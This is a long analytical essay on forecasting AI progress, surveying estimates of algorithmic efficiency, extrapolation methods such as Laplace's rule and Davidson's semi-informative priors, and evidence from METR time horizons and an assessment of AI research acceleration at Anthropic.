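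A model that people have trained twice makes the idea concrete. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. In Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*|

Gundlach (2026) breaks the saving down into hardware that was about ten times cheaper per operation, about a third as many operations, and a remaining factor of a little over two from keeping the chips busier. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

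Developers rarely retrain old models like this, so most estimates are statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law and assumed that each year's methods make a model's parameters and data worth a fixed percentage more than the year before:

N_effective = N × e^(a × years), and likewise for D.

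They then looked for the growth rates that best fitted the scores. The computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period. Even so, they found that growth in computing contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

Later estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of that study, reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Central estimates ran from 3 to about 20 times a year, and his own best guess was 10, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure. It measures how quickly developers reduce the computing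 needed to match a level of performance that has already been reached. Catching up can be easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output.

Ho gives an example of how badly a few data points can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of more than 200 million (5¹²) in a year.

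Training compute also explains less of AI's progress than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model. On some tests, reasoning at length before answering improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have, though these models cost more to run.

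No comparable record exists for language models in the decades before 2012, but older branches of computing offer some evidence. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap" experiment on programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so better methods had mattered about as much as better hardware. Karpathy used modern training techniques to rebuild a 1989 system for reading handwritten digits, and it made 60% fewer errors with a model of the same size.

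### How much depends on scale

These estimates treat better methods as separate from computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. They also tested a transformer without several of the refinements added since 2017.

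The refinements helped by about the same factor at every size tested, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and calculate a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the other improvements in the calculation multiply it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

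If Gundlach and colleagues are right, many of the gains that researchers credited to a stream of new ideas came from applying a couple of ideas at ever larger scale. They illustrate this with a series of transformers that use identical methods but more computing each year. The transformers' efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

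The evidence comes from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusion relies on extrapolating the results across about five orders of magnitude of computing. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, and they suggest that better data may explain part of the gap.

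Patel and Han (2026) tested that possibility in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. With both changed together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below most other estimates. The models were small and the tests were easy multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

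Gundlach doubts that the text itself improved so much. He thinks much of the apparent gain came from using data better, for example by training on more text once instead of repeating a small collection many times. Patel and Han doubt that efficiency was the main value of better recipes. Many of these recipes stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which made it possible to use more computing.

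Advances in methods may in turn depend on computing. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and test. In that case, adding researchers would produce fewer useful discoveries if each had less computing. But scale can't explain all the progress. Ho notes that AI improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he considers better data the more likely cause.

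### Years or inputs

Nobody can yet say exactly how much each cause contributed to the progress from 1975 to 2025, but by every estimate the inputs grew enormously. Another fifty years will bring similar gains only if something keeps driving them, because the passage of time did not itself produce the earlier ones.

The small-scale experiments come closest to showing what time and ideas achieve without more computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a decade of new methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain; Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold gain over ten years. If computers had stopped improving, the field would still have progressed, but much more slowly.

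A flat budget would have a similar effect. If developers stopped increasing their spending on each training run while chips kept improving at 49% a year, training compute would grow about 54-fold in ten years, compared with nearly 10 million-fold at the current rate. By Kaplan's formula, the loss would fall by 18% instead of 55%. Methods that work best at large scale would also contribute less.

Roser draws a more optimistic lesson from the same history. AI advanced for decades with little money and few researchers, so he expects a much larger and richer field to keep advancing. That is a good reason to expect further progress while the resources remain. It is weaker support for a fifty-year forecast, because the fastest growth came from raising spending, which can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

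One more doubling of the largest training run, which takes about five months at the current rate, would add as much computing as the past fifty years did. Multiplying it by another 15 orders of magnitude, as the past fifty years did, would require a run of around 10⁴² FLOP.

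## Ways of turning past progress into a forecast

A figure like 10⁴² FLOP measures the computation developers would use, not what the resulting AI could do. Forecasting AI's abilities from past progress requires a rule of inference, and there are four main candidates.

| Rule | Takes in | Gives out | Breaks when |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much again | The change over one period | A similar change over the next period of equal length | The causes fade, or the change has no clear unit |
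| Trend to a threshold | A measured trend and a target on the same scale | A date | The trend bends, or the scale misses what matters |
| Years already spent | How long people have tried without success | A probability of success by any given date | Recent work has brought the goal visibly closer |
| Comparable goals | How long similar projects took | A probability for a project of that kind | The comparison cases are few, hand-picked or unlike AI |

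### As much again

Newman follows this rule when he compares the years from 1975 to 2025 with the next fifty. The rule needs no scale of measurement, so it is easy to apply to something as varied as AI, but it assumes that the causes of past change will continue for an equally long period.

The rule has worked well in chess, where we can check it. The best programs gained about 450 rating points between 1967 and 1976. Adding the same gain over the next nine years would have given a forecast of about 2,350 for 1985, and the best programs were rated roughly 2,300 that year. The rule works less well near a ceiling. Stockfish is about 1,700 points stronger than the best program of 1976, and adding another 1,700 gives a rating of 5,300 by the 2070s. But Stockfish already plays almost perfectly, so it may not have nearly that much room to improve.

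One rule of thumb for estimating how long the causes of past progress will last is that something which has gone on for Y years will probably go on for about Y more. It gives even odds that fifty years of growth in computing will continue for another fifty, but only about one chance in four that the faster growth since 2010 will last that long. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), warns in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) that this kind of reasoning tends to give durations that are too short. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do. For computing too, what we know about chips, money and electricity should count for more than the age of the trend.

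### Extending a trend to a threshold

In 1976 a chess forecaster could have done better than "as much again". Programs were gaining about 50 rating points a year. The best one was rated 1,900 and the world champion 2,700, so at that rate programs would close the 800-point gap in 16 years, by 1992. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The forecast would have been five years early over a 21-year span, which is a good result. It was possible because programs and champions were rated on the same scale and everybody knew the champion's rating.

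When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a threshold is the number of doublings needed times the doubling time. METR, for example, measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The record in December 2025 was 2 hours 53 minutes. A 40-hour working week is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings, so the trend would reach it after 27 months, in early 2028.

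That is a forecast about software tasks of a certain length. To turn it into a forecast of AGI, we must also assume that an AI with some particular time horizon could do virtually any mental task, and the trend provides no evidence for that. Sarma and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the approach, because nobody is sure how what researchers can measure relates to general intelligence. They also warn that developers may train for a test instead of the ability it is meant to measure, and that extrapolating a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or plateau that would interrupt it. Some forecasters have instead set the threshold for AGI at the computing power of the human brain, but estimates of that vary by orders of magnitude.

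Many scales also have a maximum below the target level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. A straight line through those scores reaches 149% in 2030, but the maximum possible score is 100%.

### How error grows with the horizon

Even a well-measured trend becomes less reliable the further ahead we extend it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much less reliable, using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They picked a past date, forecast later costs from the six years of data before it, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

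In their model, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is a steady trend plus a random shock. The shocks do not cancel out. A bad year leaves the technology behind its old trend line, and it has no tendency to catch up. Forecasts therefore go wrong for two reasons: new shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from a limited stretch of noisy data. For a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, the typical squared error is roughly

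τ + τ²/m

times the square of a typical yearly shock.

With fifty years of data, the squared error of a forecast one year ahead is 1 + 1/50, or about 1. For a forecast fifty years ahead, it is 50 + 2,500/50 = 100. Half of that comes from future shocks and half from uncertainty about the slope. The error is the square root, so a fifty-year forecast is typically off by ten times the size of a typical yearly shock. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tended to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Allowing for that raises the typical error to about 14 yearly shocks.

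How much this matters depends on the technology. The calculations below use their estimates of trend and noise, and are for a hypothetical forecaster with fifty years of data on each technology.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Central forecast after 50 years | Range covering about 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 70 billion times cheaper | 90 million to 60 trillion times cheaper |
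| Solar modules | 10% | 150 times cheaper | 2 to 10,000 times cheaper |
| Aluminium | 2% | 2.7 times cheaper | 3.5 times dearer to 25 times cheaper |

The range of forecast costs for transistors is enormous, but all of it lies far below today's cost, while for aluminium the forecaster can't be sure whether the cost will rise or fall. The same errors make dates uncertain. If the central trend reaches a threshold in fifty years, the actual date could easily be about 13 years earlier or later for transistors, and about 40 years earlier or later for solar modules.

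AI's record is less useful than fifty years of data at a steady pace would be, because the pace changed around 2010. If a forecast uses only the 16 years since then, the variance of its error is 50 + 2,500/16, or about 206, instead of 100. This makes the typical error over 40% larger.

These figures are probably too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts up to twenty years ahead, well short of fifty. They also dropped 13 technologies with no clear record of improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. At the longer horizons they tested, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. Computers may be an exception, since long-run studies suggest that they improved faster than a steady exponential. Farmer and Lafond take this as a sign that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

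AI advanced because its inputs grew, so a forecaster might hope to do better by tracking inputs instead of years. Costs can be forecast in a similar way, using Wright's law, which ties them to the total number of units ever produced, instead of Moore's law, which ties them to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws and finds that their forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

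All of this concerns the cost of a fixed product, such as a watt of solar capacity. The formula can give error bars for the future price of computing, but not for AI's ability in general, because nobody has fifty years of yearly measurements of that ability on a single scale.

### Counting the years already spent

If no scale extends to the target, a forecaster can instead use the cruder fact that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, and have not yet succeeded.

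In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that all its possible values are equally likely at the outset. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The rule can be applied to AGI by replacing days with years and sunrises with failures to achieve it. After N years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2).

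Davidson shows why this is too generous. Before any research has taken place, N is zero, so the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. It would have been unreasonable to believe this at Dartmouth. The results also depend on the arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

He keeps Laplace's structure but makes its hidden assumptions adjustable. His version has four inputs:

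- The *trial* is the unit of effort that might succeed, to begin with a calendar year.
- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It represents how hard the goal looked before anyone had tried.
- The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower that chance. It works as if the forecaster had already seen some imaginary trials, and a higher number means more confidence in the starting estimate.
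- The *start date* is when failures begin to count as evidence.

If the first-trial probability is 1/k and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (k + n/v).

Suppose the chance of success on the first trial is 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson considers the drop too small with ten virtual successes and too large with a tenth of one. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

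With one virtual success the arithmetic is simple. After n failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (k + n − 1)/(k + n), and the chance that the one after it fails too is (k + n)/(k + n + 1). When we multiply these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success within m more years is therefore

1 − (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1).

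The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 count as failures, so n = 70. For the next fifty years, m = 50. Laplace's rule is the case k = 2, which gives a probability of 1 − 71/121, or 41%.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 50 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within 50 years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8% | 4.5% |

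Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the confidence of someone who expected quick success, but should hardly change the forecast of someone who always expected AGI to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. A very low probability has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI is extremely hard to build.

The start date matters less if each year is weighted by the technical progress made in it. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so one could count failures from 5000 BC. Counting every year equally would cut the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a modern one. When Davidson weights years by progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as roughly 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability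 of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3%, compared with 4% for a 1956 start.

### Comparable scientific goals

The answer therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which no amount of counting failed years can supply. Davidson estimates it from other projects.

Davidson thinks the most relevant comparison is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11, with a median completion time of 75 years. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/k gives even odds of success within k − 1 years, so a median of 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. That would put the chance of AGI in the next fifty years at about 26%. But all 11 projects succeeded, so the list doesn't show how often such projects fail. To allow for this, he also gives a more conservative first-trial probability of 1/300, which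 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort.

His other comparisons provide upper limits or weaker evidence. He calculates that the figure should be below 1/130 if history contains two changes on the scale that AGI might bring. Researchers are also pursuing many other potentially transformative technologies, and a figure much above 1/100 for each would mean an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. The research project AI Impacts found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.

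The last figure depends on how a forecaster uses the base rate. If AGI's true chance of arriving is 1/170 each year, its chance of arriving within the next fifty years is 26%, however long people have already tried. If 1/170 is only a starting estimate, which seventy years of failure should lower, the fifty-year chance is 17%. The old rate may no longer hold even for mathematical conjectures, because AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in 2026, after AI Impacts collected its data.

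Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and thinks reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

### Counting research and computing

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. In one variation, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done as a trial. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will need. He sets the probabilities so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, gets the same forecast as before. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so its trials accumulate about two and a half times as fast.

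In another variation, each 1% increase in the largest training run to date counts as a trial. That gives about 35 trials a year at the pace of Moore's law and about 160 at the recent fivefold annual growth. This version gives the highest probabilities, partly because Davidson puts half its weight on a late start date, when computing on the scale of the human brain became affordable.

His estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, made when there had been none by 2020, were:

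| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central combined figure, he gave each of the three methods an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. The same procedure gives a probability of about 20% for AGI by 2100, with a low estimate of 5% and a high one of 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 11% by 2050, which suggests roughly 15% by Newman's date of 2075.

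Some of the inputs are now out of date. The central forecast assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop growing. Davidson put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million. At the recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, that would reach $1 billion in under five years. If AGI depends mainly on computing, faster growth means more trials, so the method would now give a higher probability of AGI by any given date.

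### Two objections

Research builds on earlier research, and the chance of creating AGI must have been close to zero at first and risen later. No experiment run in 1956 could have produced AGI that year. On this view, a "first trial" has no clear meaning, and neither does a probability assigned to it.

Davidson accepts that the picture of repeated trials is unrealistic. One of his replies is to start counting later, once success had become conceivable. Another is to divide AGI into several parts, each with its own trials, and require every part to succeed, which makes early success much less likely. But if the chance of success in the first hundred years is held fixed, the forecast for 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts, and to 6.9% with a hundred.

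His more basic reply is that the trials are unnecessary, because only the distribution they produce over the total time AGI will take matters. On this view, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that someone in 1956 should have given even odds to AGI taking more than 299 years. That claim is clear, and people can debate it without imagining any trials. I find this convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but the figure of 299 years remains as uncertain as before.

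The other objection, that the method leaves out how far AI has come, is harder to answer. Between 2021 and 2025, AI systems learned to hold fluent conversations, write working software and win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the yearly version, those five years count only as five more failures. Davidson calculated in advance that if there were still no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Few people who watched those years would have lowered their forecasts.

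Davidson deliberately left this evidence out. He wanted a starting point for someone who had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI and whether AGI had arrived. Readers can then adjust it based on what AI can do. He also says the method is less useful when people can measure what fraction of the work is complete, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. So the dispute is mostly about whether anyone can measure that fraction for AI.

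Davidson's forecasts are for AGI that costs no more than a human worker. Newman's target also includes physical work, so its probability by any date can't be higher. The method is too coarse to show how much lower it should be, because the comparisons used to set the first-trial probability would be much the same for either target.

### The missing distance

The number of problems that remain changes the forecast more than any refinement of Laplace's rule does. In the worked example, the rule gives a 41% chance of solving a single problem within fifty years after seventy years of failed effort. If AGI requires solving two such problems, and the two are independent, the chance of solving both is 0.41², or 17%. With three it is 7%, and with five about 1%. Real problems are rarely so independent, and one good idea may solve several.

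Equal-span reasoning therefore supports a forecast of much more change, provided that the causes last, but it can't be used to predict what level AI will reach. A chess forecaster in 1976 could subtract 1,900 from 2,700 to find how far programs had to go. For AI as a whole, there is not yet an agreed number for either the current level or the level it would have to reach.

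## Whether progress is speeding up

Forecasters can ask whether AI progress is speeding up even if they don't know how far AI has to go. People use "speeding up" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a quantity gains more each year than it did the year before. This happens in ordinary exponential growth, such as doubling every year, even though the growth rate stays the same. In the stronger sense, the growth rate itself rises.

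| Year | Steady: doubles every year | Accelerating: ×2, then ×3, ×4, ×5, ×6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 |

On a logarithmic chart, where equal steps upward mean multiplying by equal factors, steady growth is a straight line and accelerating growth curves upwards.

Some accelerating curves reach infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months. The quantity would then double infinitely many times within ten years, which no real quantity can do. Such a curve, when fitted to data, must therefore fail before that date, but the fit doesn't show how long before.

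A total can also grow faster each year without any of its parts speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company starts at 9 and triples each year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. Its yearly growth factor rises from 3.7 to 4.9 to 6.9, but can never exceed the faster company's factor of 10.

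### From Adams to Kurzweil

Henry Adams moved from the weaker sense to the stronger one. His 1904 law drew on coal figures showing that output doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is only steady exponential growth. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he proposed that history falls into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams took the square-root rule from a loose analogy with physics and had no good series of measurements to test it.

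In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because each generation of technology supplies better tools for building the next, and success attracts more money. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its final rate, the twenty-first century would contain 20 + 40 + … + 10,240 years of progress at the rate of 2000, roughly his figure of 20,000 years.

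Nobody can check that figure, because there is no known way to measure a "year of progress". His claim about computers is easier to test. He wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001. Epoch AI finds growth of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. The two measures cover different machines, but they show no sign that the rate kept rising. The physicist Theodore Modis had warned that such curves tend to level off. Growth in training compute did speed up after 2010, mostly because companies spent more.

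### World economic output

Newman's broadest evidence of acceleration is world economic output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, so the doubling time fell from more than two centuries to 33 years.

However, growth since 1950 looks like a plain exponential. If anything, it has slowed, from 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, when Europe and Japan were rebuilding, to roughly 3% a year since. This is a serious problem for extending the older curve, because the rate stopped rising in the decades when computers spread.

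Both observations make sense if the cause of the earlier acceleration stopped working. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. That loop broke once people in richer countries began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. AI could in principle restore the loop, since a company can spend its revenue on chips and use them to run more AI systems that do research. World output is therefore poor evidence that progress is accelerating now, but it gives some reason to take seriously the possibility that AI could restore the loop.

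### METR's time horizons

More direct evidence comes from tests of AI itself. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compares its successes with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is half. If b = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

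METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but was much shorter in recent years. METR's next major revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
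|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, January 2026 estimate | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days | 10-fold |

Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. METR found a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with the older set and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But the older set showed a speed-up too. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

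One explanation for the faster pace, rapid growth in *reinforcement learning*, implies that the pace will slow again. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers now do a large amount of this after the initial training on text. It was a small part of training budgets at first, so developers could increase it very quickly without raising the total much. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January estimates, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. The November figure shows no slowdown, though a trend fitted across several years would be slow to reveal one.

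Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested the statistics. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

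The fast growth mostly came after models had crossed the easy stretch, so that stretch is unlikely to have created a false acceleration. On METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with the first GPT-4, in March 2023, to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It doubled every 5.7 months over that period, mostly on the easy stretch. Nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months on harder tasks. Each estimate could be off by a factor of about two, so the exact contrast is uncertain, but correcting for difficulty would strengthen the case for acceleration.

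The other reanalysis concerns the human times. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even if only a few people tried it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best engineers, their fast times would make recent horizons look too short and growth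 look too slow.

The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It attributes the wide interval to the model already being able to do nearly every task in the set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where success depended on judgement.

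A more basic objection is that progress on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in those companies with the length implied by METR's trend. For September 2026, he extrapolates a task length of 26.7 hours from test results, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. He also finds that this estimate grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did.

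The size of this gap is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. The gap is weaker evidence about whether progress is speeding up. Four months is a short period, and employees probably give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. Naam himself considers whether some of the tasks were impossible and whether Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies.

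### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by about 6 points a year.

The pace more than doubled at about the time time horizons also began to grow faster. But Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, which fits a single change to a faster pace better than a pace that keeps rising. The scale also has no natural unit, so the same test results would show acceleration if its upper part were stretched and a slowdown if it were compressed.

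### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither series shows how much of the change comes from *research feedback*, meaning AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. To investigate that, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

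The main published measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had become "around twice" as fast, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends on which models and methods are used. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations for the difference between the all-developer figure and Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of Anthropic's apparent speed-up comes from earlier scores that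 were too low.

Unreleased models also matter, because Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with no change of pace afterwards, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The jump came with Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, which was previously Anthropic's largest. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. If so, progress is still faster than before, but some of the year's gain came from an increase in model size that Anthropic can't repeat every year.

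METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute to the most important parts of model training, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions there on its own. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

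Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public evidence therefore supports the 1.9, but the 80% rests largely on METR's judgement.

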